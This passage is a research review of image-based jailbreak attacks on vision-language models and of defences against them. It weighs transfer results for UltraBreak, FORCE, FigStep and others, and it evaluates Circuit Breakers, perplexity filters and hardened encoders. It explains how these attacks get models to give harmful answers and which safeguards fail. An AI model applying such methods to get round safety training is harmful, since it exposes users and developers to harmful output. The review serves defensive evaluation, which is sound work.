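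Two other results suggest that the missing baseline may be high. The group whose attack is described next tested the same LLaVA-1.6 model on AdvBench with the same automatic judge. With no attack and one attempt per request, the model gave harmful answers to 21% of requests, about half of FORCE's 44%. Lin and colleagues also added random noise to their images before showing them to Idefics3. Even when the noise was as strong as the attack's pixel changes, the success rate was 62 or 63%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 64% without noise. They take this as a sign that the attack is robust, but the success rate would also stay about the same if Idefics3 answered many of these requests regardless of the image.

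The experiments give only limited support to the explanations that inspired FORCE. On Idefics3, the part of the method that deals with early layers raised the rate by 2 requests out of 100 when used alone, and the part that deals with fine grain raised it by 6. Randomly varying the image during optimisation, an older technique from work on image classifiers, came within 4 points of FORCE on all five open targets. Optimising on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP together did not consistently improve on LLaVA-1.5 alone, which agrees with the 2024 study.

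On the three commercial models, FORCE succeeded on at most 10 of 100 MaliciousInstruct requests, the same number as the ordinary attack. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on these models, but this is a relative figure based on changes such as one success becoming two. The published examples are mild. The GPT-5 answer gives cautious advice on cannabis edibles, and the Claude answer discusses licensed pest control.

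Lin and colleagues call Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL early-fusion models and suggest that the difference in architecture explains the low success rates on them. But both models connect a separate vision encoder to a language model, so they are not early-fusion in the sense used here. Text suffixes made on a Mistral model also had success rates of only 13% and 5% on them. Stronger safety training would explain both failures.

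### An image from a single source model

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their attack, UltraBreak, restricts the optimisation to smooth patterns that still work when moved and rotated, and it rewards answers close in meaning to the target response instead of one exact wording. They optimised a single universal image on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and tested it on five other open models.

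On SafeBench, with 315 requests not used in the optimisation, the average success rate on the five targets was 71.05%, against 40.57% with no attack. It was 52.19% on AdvBench, against 5.96% with no attack, and 58.50% on MM-SafetyBench, against 35.10%.

Two of the five targets, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL, come from the same developer as the source, although Cui and colleagues note that the three models had different training pipelines. LLaVA-1.6, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V belong to other families. As far as the developers have disclosed, none of the five uses the source's encoder.

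The study also found that jailbreaks made by ordinary optimisation still fail to transfer, even on models newer than any in the 2024 study. An older attack, which optimises an image and a text suffix together, succeeded on 98% of SafeBench requests on Qwen2-VL, its source model. Its average success rate on the five target models was 20%, half the rate with no attack.

### How much the image contributes

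UltraBreak does not use the image alone. It also adds text to each request, asking for a list of steps and telling the model how to begin its answer. Cui and colleagues measured the effect of this text without any image on four of the five targets. They also tested an image made with their new objective but without the constraints on its pattern:

| Benchmark and target | Request alone | Added text, no image | Added text, unconstrained image | Added text, UltraBreak image |
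|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86% | 51.11% | 49.21% | 72.70% |
| SafeBench, Qwen2.5-VL | 14.29% | 12.38% | 27.30% | 60.32% |
| SafeBench, LLaVA-1.6 | 80.32% | 92.06% | 83.81% | 88.25% |
| SafeBench, GLM-4.1V | 46.03% | 7.62% | 47.62% | 66.03% |
| AdvBench, Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92% | 10.38% | 27.69% | 71.92% |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.00% | 0.38% | 2.31% | 35.77% |
| AdvBench, LLaVA-1.6 | 21.35% | 91.15% | 80.00% | 92.88% |
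| AdvBench, GLM-4.1V | 2.12% | 2.12% | 9.42% | 30.00% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text accounts for almost all of the attack's success. The model answered 92% of SafeBench requests with the text alone and slightly fewer when the image was added. On AdvBench, the text alone raised the rate from 21% to 91%, and the image added less than 2 points. LLaVA-1.6 therefore provides no evidence that the image transfers, even though it has the highest success rate of the five targets on both benchmarks. Excluding it lowers the AdvBench average from 52% to 42%.

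GLM-4.1V, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is the most informative target. With the image, its SafeBench rate is 66.03%, which is 58 points higher than with the added text but without the image (7.62%), and 20 points higher than with the plain request. The gains differ because the added text lowered the rate well below that of the plain request, perhaps because the model detected an attempt to manipulate it. The 20-point gain is the better measure of what the image adds for an attacker, who could leave the text out.

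The unconstrained image is also a useful control because Cui and colleagues found that it was overfitted to the source model. It still raised the attack success rate on GLM-4.1V from 7.62% to 47.62%, so most of the 58-point increase may come from having any picture beside the text. Cui and colleagues did not test an ordinary photograph with the same text, which would have checked this directly. The UltraBreak image scored 18 points higher than the unconstrained one on SafeBench and 21 points higher on AdvBench.

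Chance can't explain an effect of about 20 points, since the standard error of the difference is about 4 points on SafeBench and less on AdvBench. On the two Qwen targets, the UltraBreak image beat the unconstrained image by 23 to 44 points. Kimi-VL's rate rose from 39 to 68% on SafeBench and from 4 to 30% on AdvBench, but Cui and colleagues did not test Kimi-VL with the text alone. The well-controlled evidence for transfer to another family therefore comes from only one model.

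The models did more than open their answers agreeably. The HarmBench classifier, which Schaeffer and colleagues had found unreliable, judged whether the attacks succeeded, but a second automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored how specific and convincing the answers were from 0 to 1. On AdvBench, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.19 for GLM-4.1V and from 0.02 to 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL. These averages are low, in line with success on about a third of requests.

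### Why the constraints might help

The constraints and the looser objective worked better together than either did alone. Averaged over the four targets in the table, the SafeBench rate was 52% without the constraints, 56% with the constraints but the ordinary objective, and 72% with both.

Cui and colleagues argue that the looser objective helps by smoothing the loss. When they plotted the loss around a partly optimised image, the ordinary objective produced many scattered dips and the looser one produced broad basins. This only partly agrees with Lin and colleagues' account of sharp minima, because the constraints improved transfer on three of the four targets even with the ordinary objective, although they made the loss more uneven. Smoothness seems to matter partly because it lets the optimisation find a good image at all under tight constraints.

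Without constraints, the optimised image has no visible structure. Adding random movement and rotation during optimisation produced patterns resembling letters, and the smoothing made them clearer. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer because developers train most VLMs to read text in pictures. If so, UltraBreak and the altered photographs that make many models misdescribe a picture both seem to rely on visual content that many encoders detect. Nobody has shown how the models interpret the letter-like patterns, or whether similar shapes drawn by hand would have any effect.

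Images made on most of the models raised attack success rates on the others, but images made on LLaVA-1.6 transferred less well. LLaVA-1.6 already complies with most requests, so an image optimised on it has few refusals to overcome. The Prismatic models in the 2024 study were also weak at refusing requests, which may be one reason that images made on them did not transfer, though using backbones with stronger safety training made no visible difference in that study.

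### Small and large closed models

Cui and colleagues tried the image on three small commercial models, using a set of requests from which they had removed the most harmful:

| Closed model | No attack | Older image-and-text attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.00% | 37.78% | 38.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.00% | 6.00% | 42.00% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.00% | 0.00% | 16.00% |
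| Average | 20.00% | 14.59% | 32.26% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests per model. If so, each rise is about 1.5 standard errors, and the three combined are a little over two. The increase is probably real, but the image may not have caused it. The closed models were not tested with the added text alone, and on open models that text changed the rate by anywhere from -38 to +70 points. The older attack did about as well as UltraBreak on GPT-4.1-nano, although it had failed on the open targets.

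The effect disappeared on larger models. GPT-5 went from 24 to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 30 to 20%. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between these models and the source. In their tests on open Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger source and weakened with a larger target. They could not test this explanation with a source comparable in size to the commercial models. Better safety training explains the result equally well, because larger commercial models usually have that too.

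### A picture that already does much of the work

In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (August 2026), Li, Cao and colleagues claim that their attack transfers to GPT-4o, Gemini and Baidu's ERNIE. They start from a picture related to the harmful request and change it slightly so that a public CLIP encoder associates it more strongly with the request. This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who altered photographs to fool closed models.

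The optimisation doesn't use a VLM, so the attack has no source VLM in the sense of the 2024 study. Its success or failure therefore can't directly test whether jailbreaks transfer between VLMs. Its method is closer to that of attacks that change what a model sees.

The controls on MiniGPT-4 show how much the starting picture contributes:

| Picture given to MiniGPT-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered starting picture | 45.0% |
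| The same picture with random noise | 46.0% |
| Picture altered by simple matching to CLIP | 18.2% |
| Picture altered by the full method | 60.0% |

The success rate was already 45% before any optimisation, and optimising the picture raised it to 60%. Simple matching to CLIP did considerably worse than leaving the picture unchanged. If the 60% comes from a single benchmark of 40 requests, as a matching figure elsewhere in the results suggests, the 15-point gain amounts to six requests and could be chance.

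Li, Cao and colleagues also varied the encoder. The success rate was 60% with CLIP, 55% with BLIP and 50% with SigLIP, compared with 45% for the unaltered picture. The researchers think similarity between the encoders may help, but that the attack does not depend on it. MiniGPT-4 uses EVA-CLIP, a different encoder from all three, so an attack on one encoder may carry over weakly to another. The samples are small enough that the order of the three could change if the experiment were repeated.

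The reported rates on closed models are 52.3% for GPT-4o, 68.9% for Gemini and 35.7% for ERNIE. The same test included other attacks, and Niu and colleagues' images averaged 38.8%. It did not include the unaltered picture, which alone reached 45% on MiniGPT-4, so it is hard to tell from the closed-model rates how much the optimised change contributed.

### The October 2026 claim

The highest recent figures come from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*. They argue that jailbreak images form connected regions rather than isolated points. On Qwen3-VL, the loss rose to 5.26 midway along a straight line between two jailbreak images but stayed near zero along a curved path that they optimised. All 21 images sampled from the curve worked, compared with 12 of 21 from the straight line. Connected regions are compatible with sharp minima, because the loss can stay low along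 a path and still rise steeply on either side of it.

They report that attacks starting from Qwen3-VL had success rates of 70% on InternVL3.5 and 79% on Gemma 3, where plain text succeeded on about 5% of requests. They also report rates of 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To obtain these images, Zhang and colleagues trained two small classifiers for each target, using pictures labelled by how that target had responded to them. The optimisation then favoured images that the classifiers scored as likely to succeed. The target therefore influenced the image through its answers, though not through its gradients. This is a realistic threat, but it is not transfer as the 2024 study defined it. Removing either classifier lowered the rate on InternVL3.5 to 39 or 55%, depending on which was removed, and the rate on Gemma 3 to about 55%. The published comparison does not include a run with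 neither classifier, which would have measured transfer from the source alone.

Their rerun of FORCE, which uses no information about the target, seems more surprising. It scored 66% on InternVL3.5 and 75% on Gemma 3. In Lin and colleagues' own tests, FORCE never exceeded 28% on Llama 3.2 Vision or Qwen2.5-VL, even with up to 100 images per request. The two sets of tests used different models, requests and judges, but that may not explain such a large gap.

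There is also a problem with the numbers themselves. Alongside success rates, Zhang and colleagues report perplexity, which measures how predictable the wording of the answers is. For the comparison attack taken from Qi and colleagues, the two quantities follow one straight line:

perplexity = 4.07 + 0.658 × success rate in per cent

This holds to within 0.02 points in all 39 combinations of three models and 13 kinds of request. On GPT-5.6, the new attack's success rate also equals 12.92 plus 1.692 times that of FigStep, which writes the request inside the picture, to within 0.02 points in 12 of the 13 kinds of request. The reported variation between runs is about 2 to 6 points, and separate measurements with that much noise do not fit a formula so closely. Unless the researchers can explain the pattern, their tables should not count as evidence for or against transfer.

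### A limit of the attack or of the models?

UltraBreak is the only one of these attacks that substantially changes the evidence on transfer. Its most informative comparison varies only the constraints on the image and keeps the source model, target models, added text and judge fixed. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the unconstrained image scored 2 points below the text alone on SafeBench, and the constrained image scored 22 points above it. Changing the optimisation could not have produced that difference if some property of the two models prevented every image from transferring. The failures of 2024 are therefore better explained by the use of ordinary gradient descent on pixels than by a property of VLMs.

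However, the case for transfer across families depends mainly on one paper's results on GLM-4.1V, which no independent group has yet repeated. The image did not measurably help the attack on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Optimised text has also done poorly on recent commercial models, so these failures may be due more to strong refusals in general than to any difficulty specific to images.

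The result fits Schaeffer and colleagues' conjecture that earlier attacks failed to transfer because an unrestricted image gives the optimiser too much freedom, since restricting the image was what helped. It fits less well with a strict version of Gupta and colleagues' hypothesis, in which an optimised image can transfer only between models with aligned internal vectors. Nobody has measured the alignment between Qwen2-VL and GLM-4.1V, but independently trained models had almost none in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The result is still compatible with a weaker version, in which most optimised images exploit one model's internal coordinates but a constrained search can find some that do not.

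These experiments show that image jailbreaks can transfer without a shared encoder. UltraBreak's image affected GLM-4.1V, whose encoder and language backbone both differ from those of the model on which the image was made. None of the experiments varied the encoder while keeping the rest of the source and target VLMs the same, as the Prismatic models would allow.

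## What the results mean for safeguards

Weak transfer hinders only attackers who can't get the weights of the model they want to attack. How much it helps developers therefore depends on whether they keep the weights private, publish them, or start from weights that someone else has published.

### Closed models

To jailbreak a closed model with an optimised image, an attacker has to make the image on another model, so weak transfer protects closed models most. Ordinary jailbreak images from unrelated open models rarely work, and even UltraBreak's image did not measurably help against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

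This protection depends on attackers having no close relative of the target model. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on eight siblings of a Prismatic model, the images usually scored close to the ceiling on that model too. Attackers might get such a relative if a company sells a closed VLM and also publishes an open one descended from the same weights, or if earlier checkpoints leak. Nobody has tested this on a commercial pair. Results from the Prismatic checkpoints suggest the risk would depend on how much training separates the two models.

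Weak transfer of jailbreaks also doesn't mean closed models are safe from altered photographs that make them describe the wrong thing. These errors matter most when software acts on the description, for instance to moderate pictures.

### Written instructions in a picture

An attacker can also write the harmful request into a picture and send it with a harmless-looking message. This attack requires no gradients and relies on reading text in images, an ability developers want every VLM to have. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested it on six open models with 500 questions. They tried each question five times, judged the answers by hand, and counted a success if any of the five was harmful.

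| Model | Question as text | Question in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

Three of the ten topics are requests for expert advice, which even the model built on Llama 2 Chat mostly answered at baseline. On the other seven topics, its rate rose from 5% to 77%. CogVLM's baseline is low because it handles questions without a picture badly, not because it refused. It often replied that the image contained no such information.

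In a smaller test with 50 questions, Gong and colleagues found that the attack worked much more often when the request was in a picture than when all the words were typed as ordinary text. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 92% of the questions with the picture and 60% with text alone. For MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat, the figures were 90% and 30%.

Their explanation is that safety training on text does not cover the same words in an image. They plotted the vectors from each model's last layer for harmless and harmful questions. On LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of question formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when shown as pictures. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a two-dimensional plot of vectors with thousands of coordinates can distort the distances between them.

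Images containing written instructions also succeeded more often than images optimised with gradients. On 150 questions that MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat never answered when asked plainly, written instructions succeeded on 38 to 86%, depending on the topic, while an image optimised with Qi and colleagues' method succeeded on 6 to 30%. Gong and colleagues report that random noise, a changed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and software that looks for text in images all failed to stop the written instructions from working.

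All six models date from 2023, and Chen and colleagues measured much lower rates with written instructions on Fuyu and Qwen-VL-Chat. Still, a developer can't count on the poor transfer of optimised images to stop written instructions, because these only require a model that can read them.

### Open-weight models

If a model's weights are public, an attacker can optimise an image directly on that model, so the attack doesn't need to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every open VLM they attacked this way.

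Image jailbreaks add little for people who run a private copy of a model, though, because they can change the model directly. Rando and colleagues found a direction in the smaller Chameleon model's internal vectors that was responsible for refusals, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then gave harmful answers to 81.3% of requests, compared with 72.5% when they used the best universal image.

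Image jailbreaks matter more when a company hosts an open model for its customers. Customers can't edit the weights on the company's servers, but they can download the same weights, optimise an image against their own copy and upload it. If the service runs the model unmodified and resizes pictures in the same way, the image should work there too.

Weak transfer does give honest users some protection against doctored pictures from strangers. *Robust CLIP* reports attacks that changed a photograph's pixel values by at most 2 of 256 levels to make LLaVA-1.5 output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks or an invitation to visit a web address. The attacks succeeded in all 150 attempts, which tested six sentences on 25 photographs each. But Bailey and colleagues' images, which had a similar aim, never worked on a model they were not optimised for, so someone who posts such a picture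 online has to guess which model its viewers use.

### Products fine-tuned from a public model

A company that fine-tunes a public VLM can keep its new weights private, but the attacker still has the original weights. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who never queries the product while making the image. Their experiments on Qwen2-VL showed that an attack combining an image with added text could succeed on more than 86% of requests to fine-tuned copies. They conclude that safety fine-tuning alone is not enough and call for defences that account for inherited weaknesses.

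A company could keep its base model secret. Jailbreak images made on Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, so an attacker would have to guess the right generation as well as the right family. But developers choose from a fairly short list of popular models, and an attacker can prepare one image for each, so secrecy would mostly slow an attacker down.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the vision encoder stopped every ordinary jailbreak image but not their new attack. Fine-tuning can also make a model markedly worse.

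### Why a failed transfer test proves little

A transfer test can make a model look much safer than it is, as one comparison in *Robust CLIP* shows. Photographs altered to attack OpenFlamingo stopped working on LLaVA after the researchers gave it an encoder hardened against small pixel changes. The hardened model's caption score was 108.8 on the altered photographs and 102.4 on a larger set of ordinary ones, so the attack seemed to have no effect. When the researchers attacked the hardened model directly, with the same 4-level limit on pixel changes, its score fell to 40.9.

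A test can also miss a vulnerability because the attack is weak. In *Robust CLIP*, the attack that forces a model to output a chosen sentence ran for 10,000 steps and was much less successful with 500. When Rando and colleagues changed one setting of their approximation to Chameleon's tokeniser, the success rate varied between 13% and 71%. Changing the target wording had about as large an effect. A tester who had tried only one poor setting would have thought Chameleon quite robust. UltraBreak likewise transferred to models on which an ordinary attack had failed.

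Small samples add to the uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 40 requests, an attack with a true success rate of 7% would still fail every time in about one test out of twenty. This calculation applies only to the attack tested, and a better one could succeed more often.

Evaluators should start with white-box attacks whenever they can get the weights, as the developer of a closed model always can. The failure of a strong white-box attack is much better evidence of robustness than any number of failed transfers. If the attack succeeds, as it has on nearly every undefended VLM so far, the developer knows that the model's safety depends on keeping the weights secret and on other safeguards.

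Outside testers without access to the target's weights should develop attacks on the most closely related public models, preferably several at once. For a fine-tuned product, these are the base model and other versions of it, and testers should design the attack to work despite changes in the weights. Gong and colleagues also recommend routinely testing images of written instructions as a baseline, which takes very few resources.

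Each test also needs controls, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts:

| Input | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Request alone | How often the model complies anyway |
| Request with the attack's added text | The effect of the text |
| The same with an ordinary photograph | The effect of having any picture |
| The same with the optimised image | The effect of the optimisation |

Few of the studies measured all four rates, even though only the text-only control showed how little UltraBreak's image added on LLaVA-1.6. Developers who report image tests on their own models would inform readers most by giving all four rates and stating whether the attack used the tested model's weights.

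### Circuit Breakers on Chameleon

Some defences act on the model's internal vectors, which both text and images affect. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that internal vectors that would have led to harmful answers no longer do. Rando and colleagues applied it to the smaller Chameleon using only text examples, then attacked the defended model with new images and text optimised using its weights.

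| Attack | Ordinary safety training | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Image for each request, first variant | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Image for each request, second variant | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| Text for each request | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| Universal image, second variant | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| Best universal text suffix | 50.0% | 5.0% |

A defence trained on text reduced the image attacks at least as much as the text attacks. This is encouraging because a developer can't foresee every kind of image. It also suggests that a safeguard can work against image attacks without being trained on images, if it acts late enough in the network.

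The 10% success rate that remained for a universal image probably overstates the risk to a deployed model, because Rando and colleagues measured all the image success rates using their approximation of the tokeniser. The second variant's images failed completely with the real tokeniser, even on the undefended model. The first variant's images work better with the real tokeniser, but its universal images succeeded on at most 3.8% of requests to the defended model even with the approximation.

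However, the defence often made the model produce gibberish full of special characters. The automatic judges sometimes counted this as harmful, so the researchers excluded such answers from the successes. When attacked with the first variant's images, the defended model refused 66% of requests and gave no successful harmful answers. The remaining answers, about a third, were neither refusals nor successes for the attack. Gibberish is safe, but it would be a serious drawback if the defence also produced it in response to harmless requests, and Rando and colleagues report no scores on those.

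They also used the same attack objective as before, which is to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. An attacker who knew how Circuit Breakers works could instead search for images that keep the model's internal vectors away from the region where the defence acts. The result is good evidence that the defence works against an attacker who has the defended weights and uses an off-the-shelf method, but not that it works against one who designs an attack around the defence.

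### Perplexity filters

Developers can sometimes catch optimised text because it looks like nonsense. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A filter rejects inputs whose perplexity is unusually high. Chameleon can predict image tokens as well as words, so the same calculation works on pictures.

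Text optimised for each request raised Chameleon's average perplexity by 2.51. The jailbreak images lowered it by 1.1 to 1.3 compared with ordinary images, so a filter that blocks high-perplexity inputs would let them through. It might also miss some jailbreak text, since the best universal suffix raised perplexity by only 0.14.

A filter could also reject unusually low perplexity. Whether that would work depends on how much perplexity varies among ordinary pictures, which the published averages don't show. An attacker could respond by adding a term to the loss that pushes perplexity back to a normal level. Such a filter hardly applies to an adapter-based model, because the connector's outputs have no probabilities from which to compute perplexity.

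Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a robust defence should include detecting when an image is jailbreaking a model. One way is to check the model's answer instead of the image. This check doesn't depend on whether the request came through an image's pixels, words written in the image or typed text, but it is only as reliable as the judge that assesses the answer.

### Hardened encoders

A developer can also train the encoder to ignore small pixel changes. *Robust CLIP* introduces a method called FARE, which fine-tunes a copy V of the original encoder V₀. For each training photograph x, it minimises

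loss(x) = max ‖ V(z) − V₀(x) ‖²

where the maximum runs over all pictures z that differ from x by no more than a fixed limit. In each round, a program searches for the small change that moves the features furthest, and training then pulls them back towards the original encoder's features for the clean photograph.

The new encoder's features for ordinary pictures stay close to the old ones, so a developer can put it into a finished VLM without retraining the connector or the backbone. Training the encoder takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify altered pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, which distorts the encoder's features for things outside those categories.

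The researchers attacked each version of LLaVA-1.5 directly. These are average scores over two sets of captions and two sets of questions:

| Encoder | Ordinary photographs | Changes of up to 2 levels | Changes of up to 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2 levels | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4 levels | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 levels | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |

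The stronger FARE encoder lowered the score on ordinary photographs by about 15%, and under the stronger attack the model kept about 40% of that reduced score. The drop was larger on questions about text in pictures, from 37.1 to 27.6, than on general questions, from 74.5 to 68.3. The model also became more prone to report objects that were not there. The attack that tries to force a chosen sentence had no successes in 150 attempts at either limit.

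The results for jailbreaks are less reassuring. The researchers ran Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder and tried 40 harmful requests. The table counts harmful answers:

| Pixel limit | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16 levels | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32 levels | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64 levels | 36 | 23 | 23 |

Images altered by up to 32 levels, eight times the limit used in training, had almost no effect on the hardened models. At 64 levels, FARE's count rose by 10 requests, more than two standard errors. A person trying to get harmful answers has no reason to limit the changes, because the picture doesn't have to look normal to anyone. The researchers call the jailbreak test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

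Hardened encoders therefore seem most useful for protecting honest users from pictures that someone else has tampered with, since that attacker has to keep the changes small. They are a weaker defence against users who tamper with pictures themselves.

They do even less against images that carry visible harmful content. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) introduces another hardened encoder, Sim-CLIP+, and tests LLaVA models against HADES, an attack that uses generated pictures. With Sim-CLIP+, HADES still succeeded on 72.3% of requests about violence and 74.0% of toxic ones. With FARE's encoder, the rates were between 74% and 77%. The paper describes this as comparable to leading defences, but the attack still works nearly three times in four. This is to be expected, because a hardened encoder is meant to represent faithfully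 what a picture shows.

Sim-CLIP+ seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. With it, LLaVA had a caption score of 115.3, almost the same as the 115.5 that *Robust CLIP* reports for the original encoder, though the two tests may differ in detail.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) presents a later method that uses text to guide the hardening. It is designed to avoid TeCoA's tendency to overfit to its training categories. FARE reduced that overfitting by not using the text encoder at all. The newer method is meant to improve recognition of altered pictures in unfamiliar categories, so it addresses misdescription more directly than jailbreaking.

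### Deliberate variation

If jailbreak images fail on models that differ in certain ways, a developer might protect a model by making it different on purpose. Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly permuting a model's weights could block attacks on internal vectors, but they did not test this.

The paper that proposes permuting a model's internal coordinates as a defence includes a proof suggesting that this would not stop image jailbreaks. The permutation only changes the coordinates, and the developer must adjust the next layer to match or the model stops working. Once that is done, every jailbreak image still works. The defence could only help against someone who inserts vectors directly into the network, for example through a soft prompt, and few services would allow that.

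The variation has to change how the model responds to unusual pictures without changing how it responds to ordinary ones. Retraining the connector is the most promising way to do this. The two-stage Prismatic model resisted images optimised on all eight of its siblings. A company could also train its model in two stages, starting from a new random connector. Karamcheti and colleagues' figures suggest that the extra stage would add roughly a quarter to a third to the computation for building the VLM, which is small compared with the computation for training the encoder and the language model. Lightly fine-tuning an existing connector probably isn't enough, since it made little difference to ordinary attacks on the Qwen2-VL copies.

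Nobody has tested this defence against an attacker who expects it. The two-stage model was tested only on images made on one-stage models. An attacker who knew the training method could build several two-stage models with different random connectors and optimise an image on all of them. If these models share enough weaknesses with the company's secret version, the image would work on that version too.

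Wang and colleagues' experiments come closest to such a test. Their results are discouraging because the attack worked without any knowledge of how the target's weights had changed. But the fine-tuned copies' weights differed only slightly from the base model's, and a connector trained from a new random start could differ much more from the original.

The missing experiment would test whether a private connector protects a model from transferred jailbreaks, and it would need fairly little compute by the standards of this research. One team would train a few secret variants of a Prismatic model, each with a new connector. Another team would train its own variants by the same recipe, optimise jailbreak images against 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of them at once, and test the images on the secret models. If the success rate rose steadily with the number of models attacked, varying the connector would only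 force attackers to train more models. If it stayed near the no-attack baseline even with 16, a private connector would be a worthwhile defence, at least against attackers who optimise pixels in the ordinary way.
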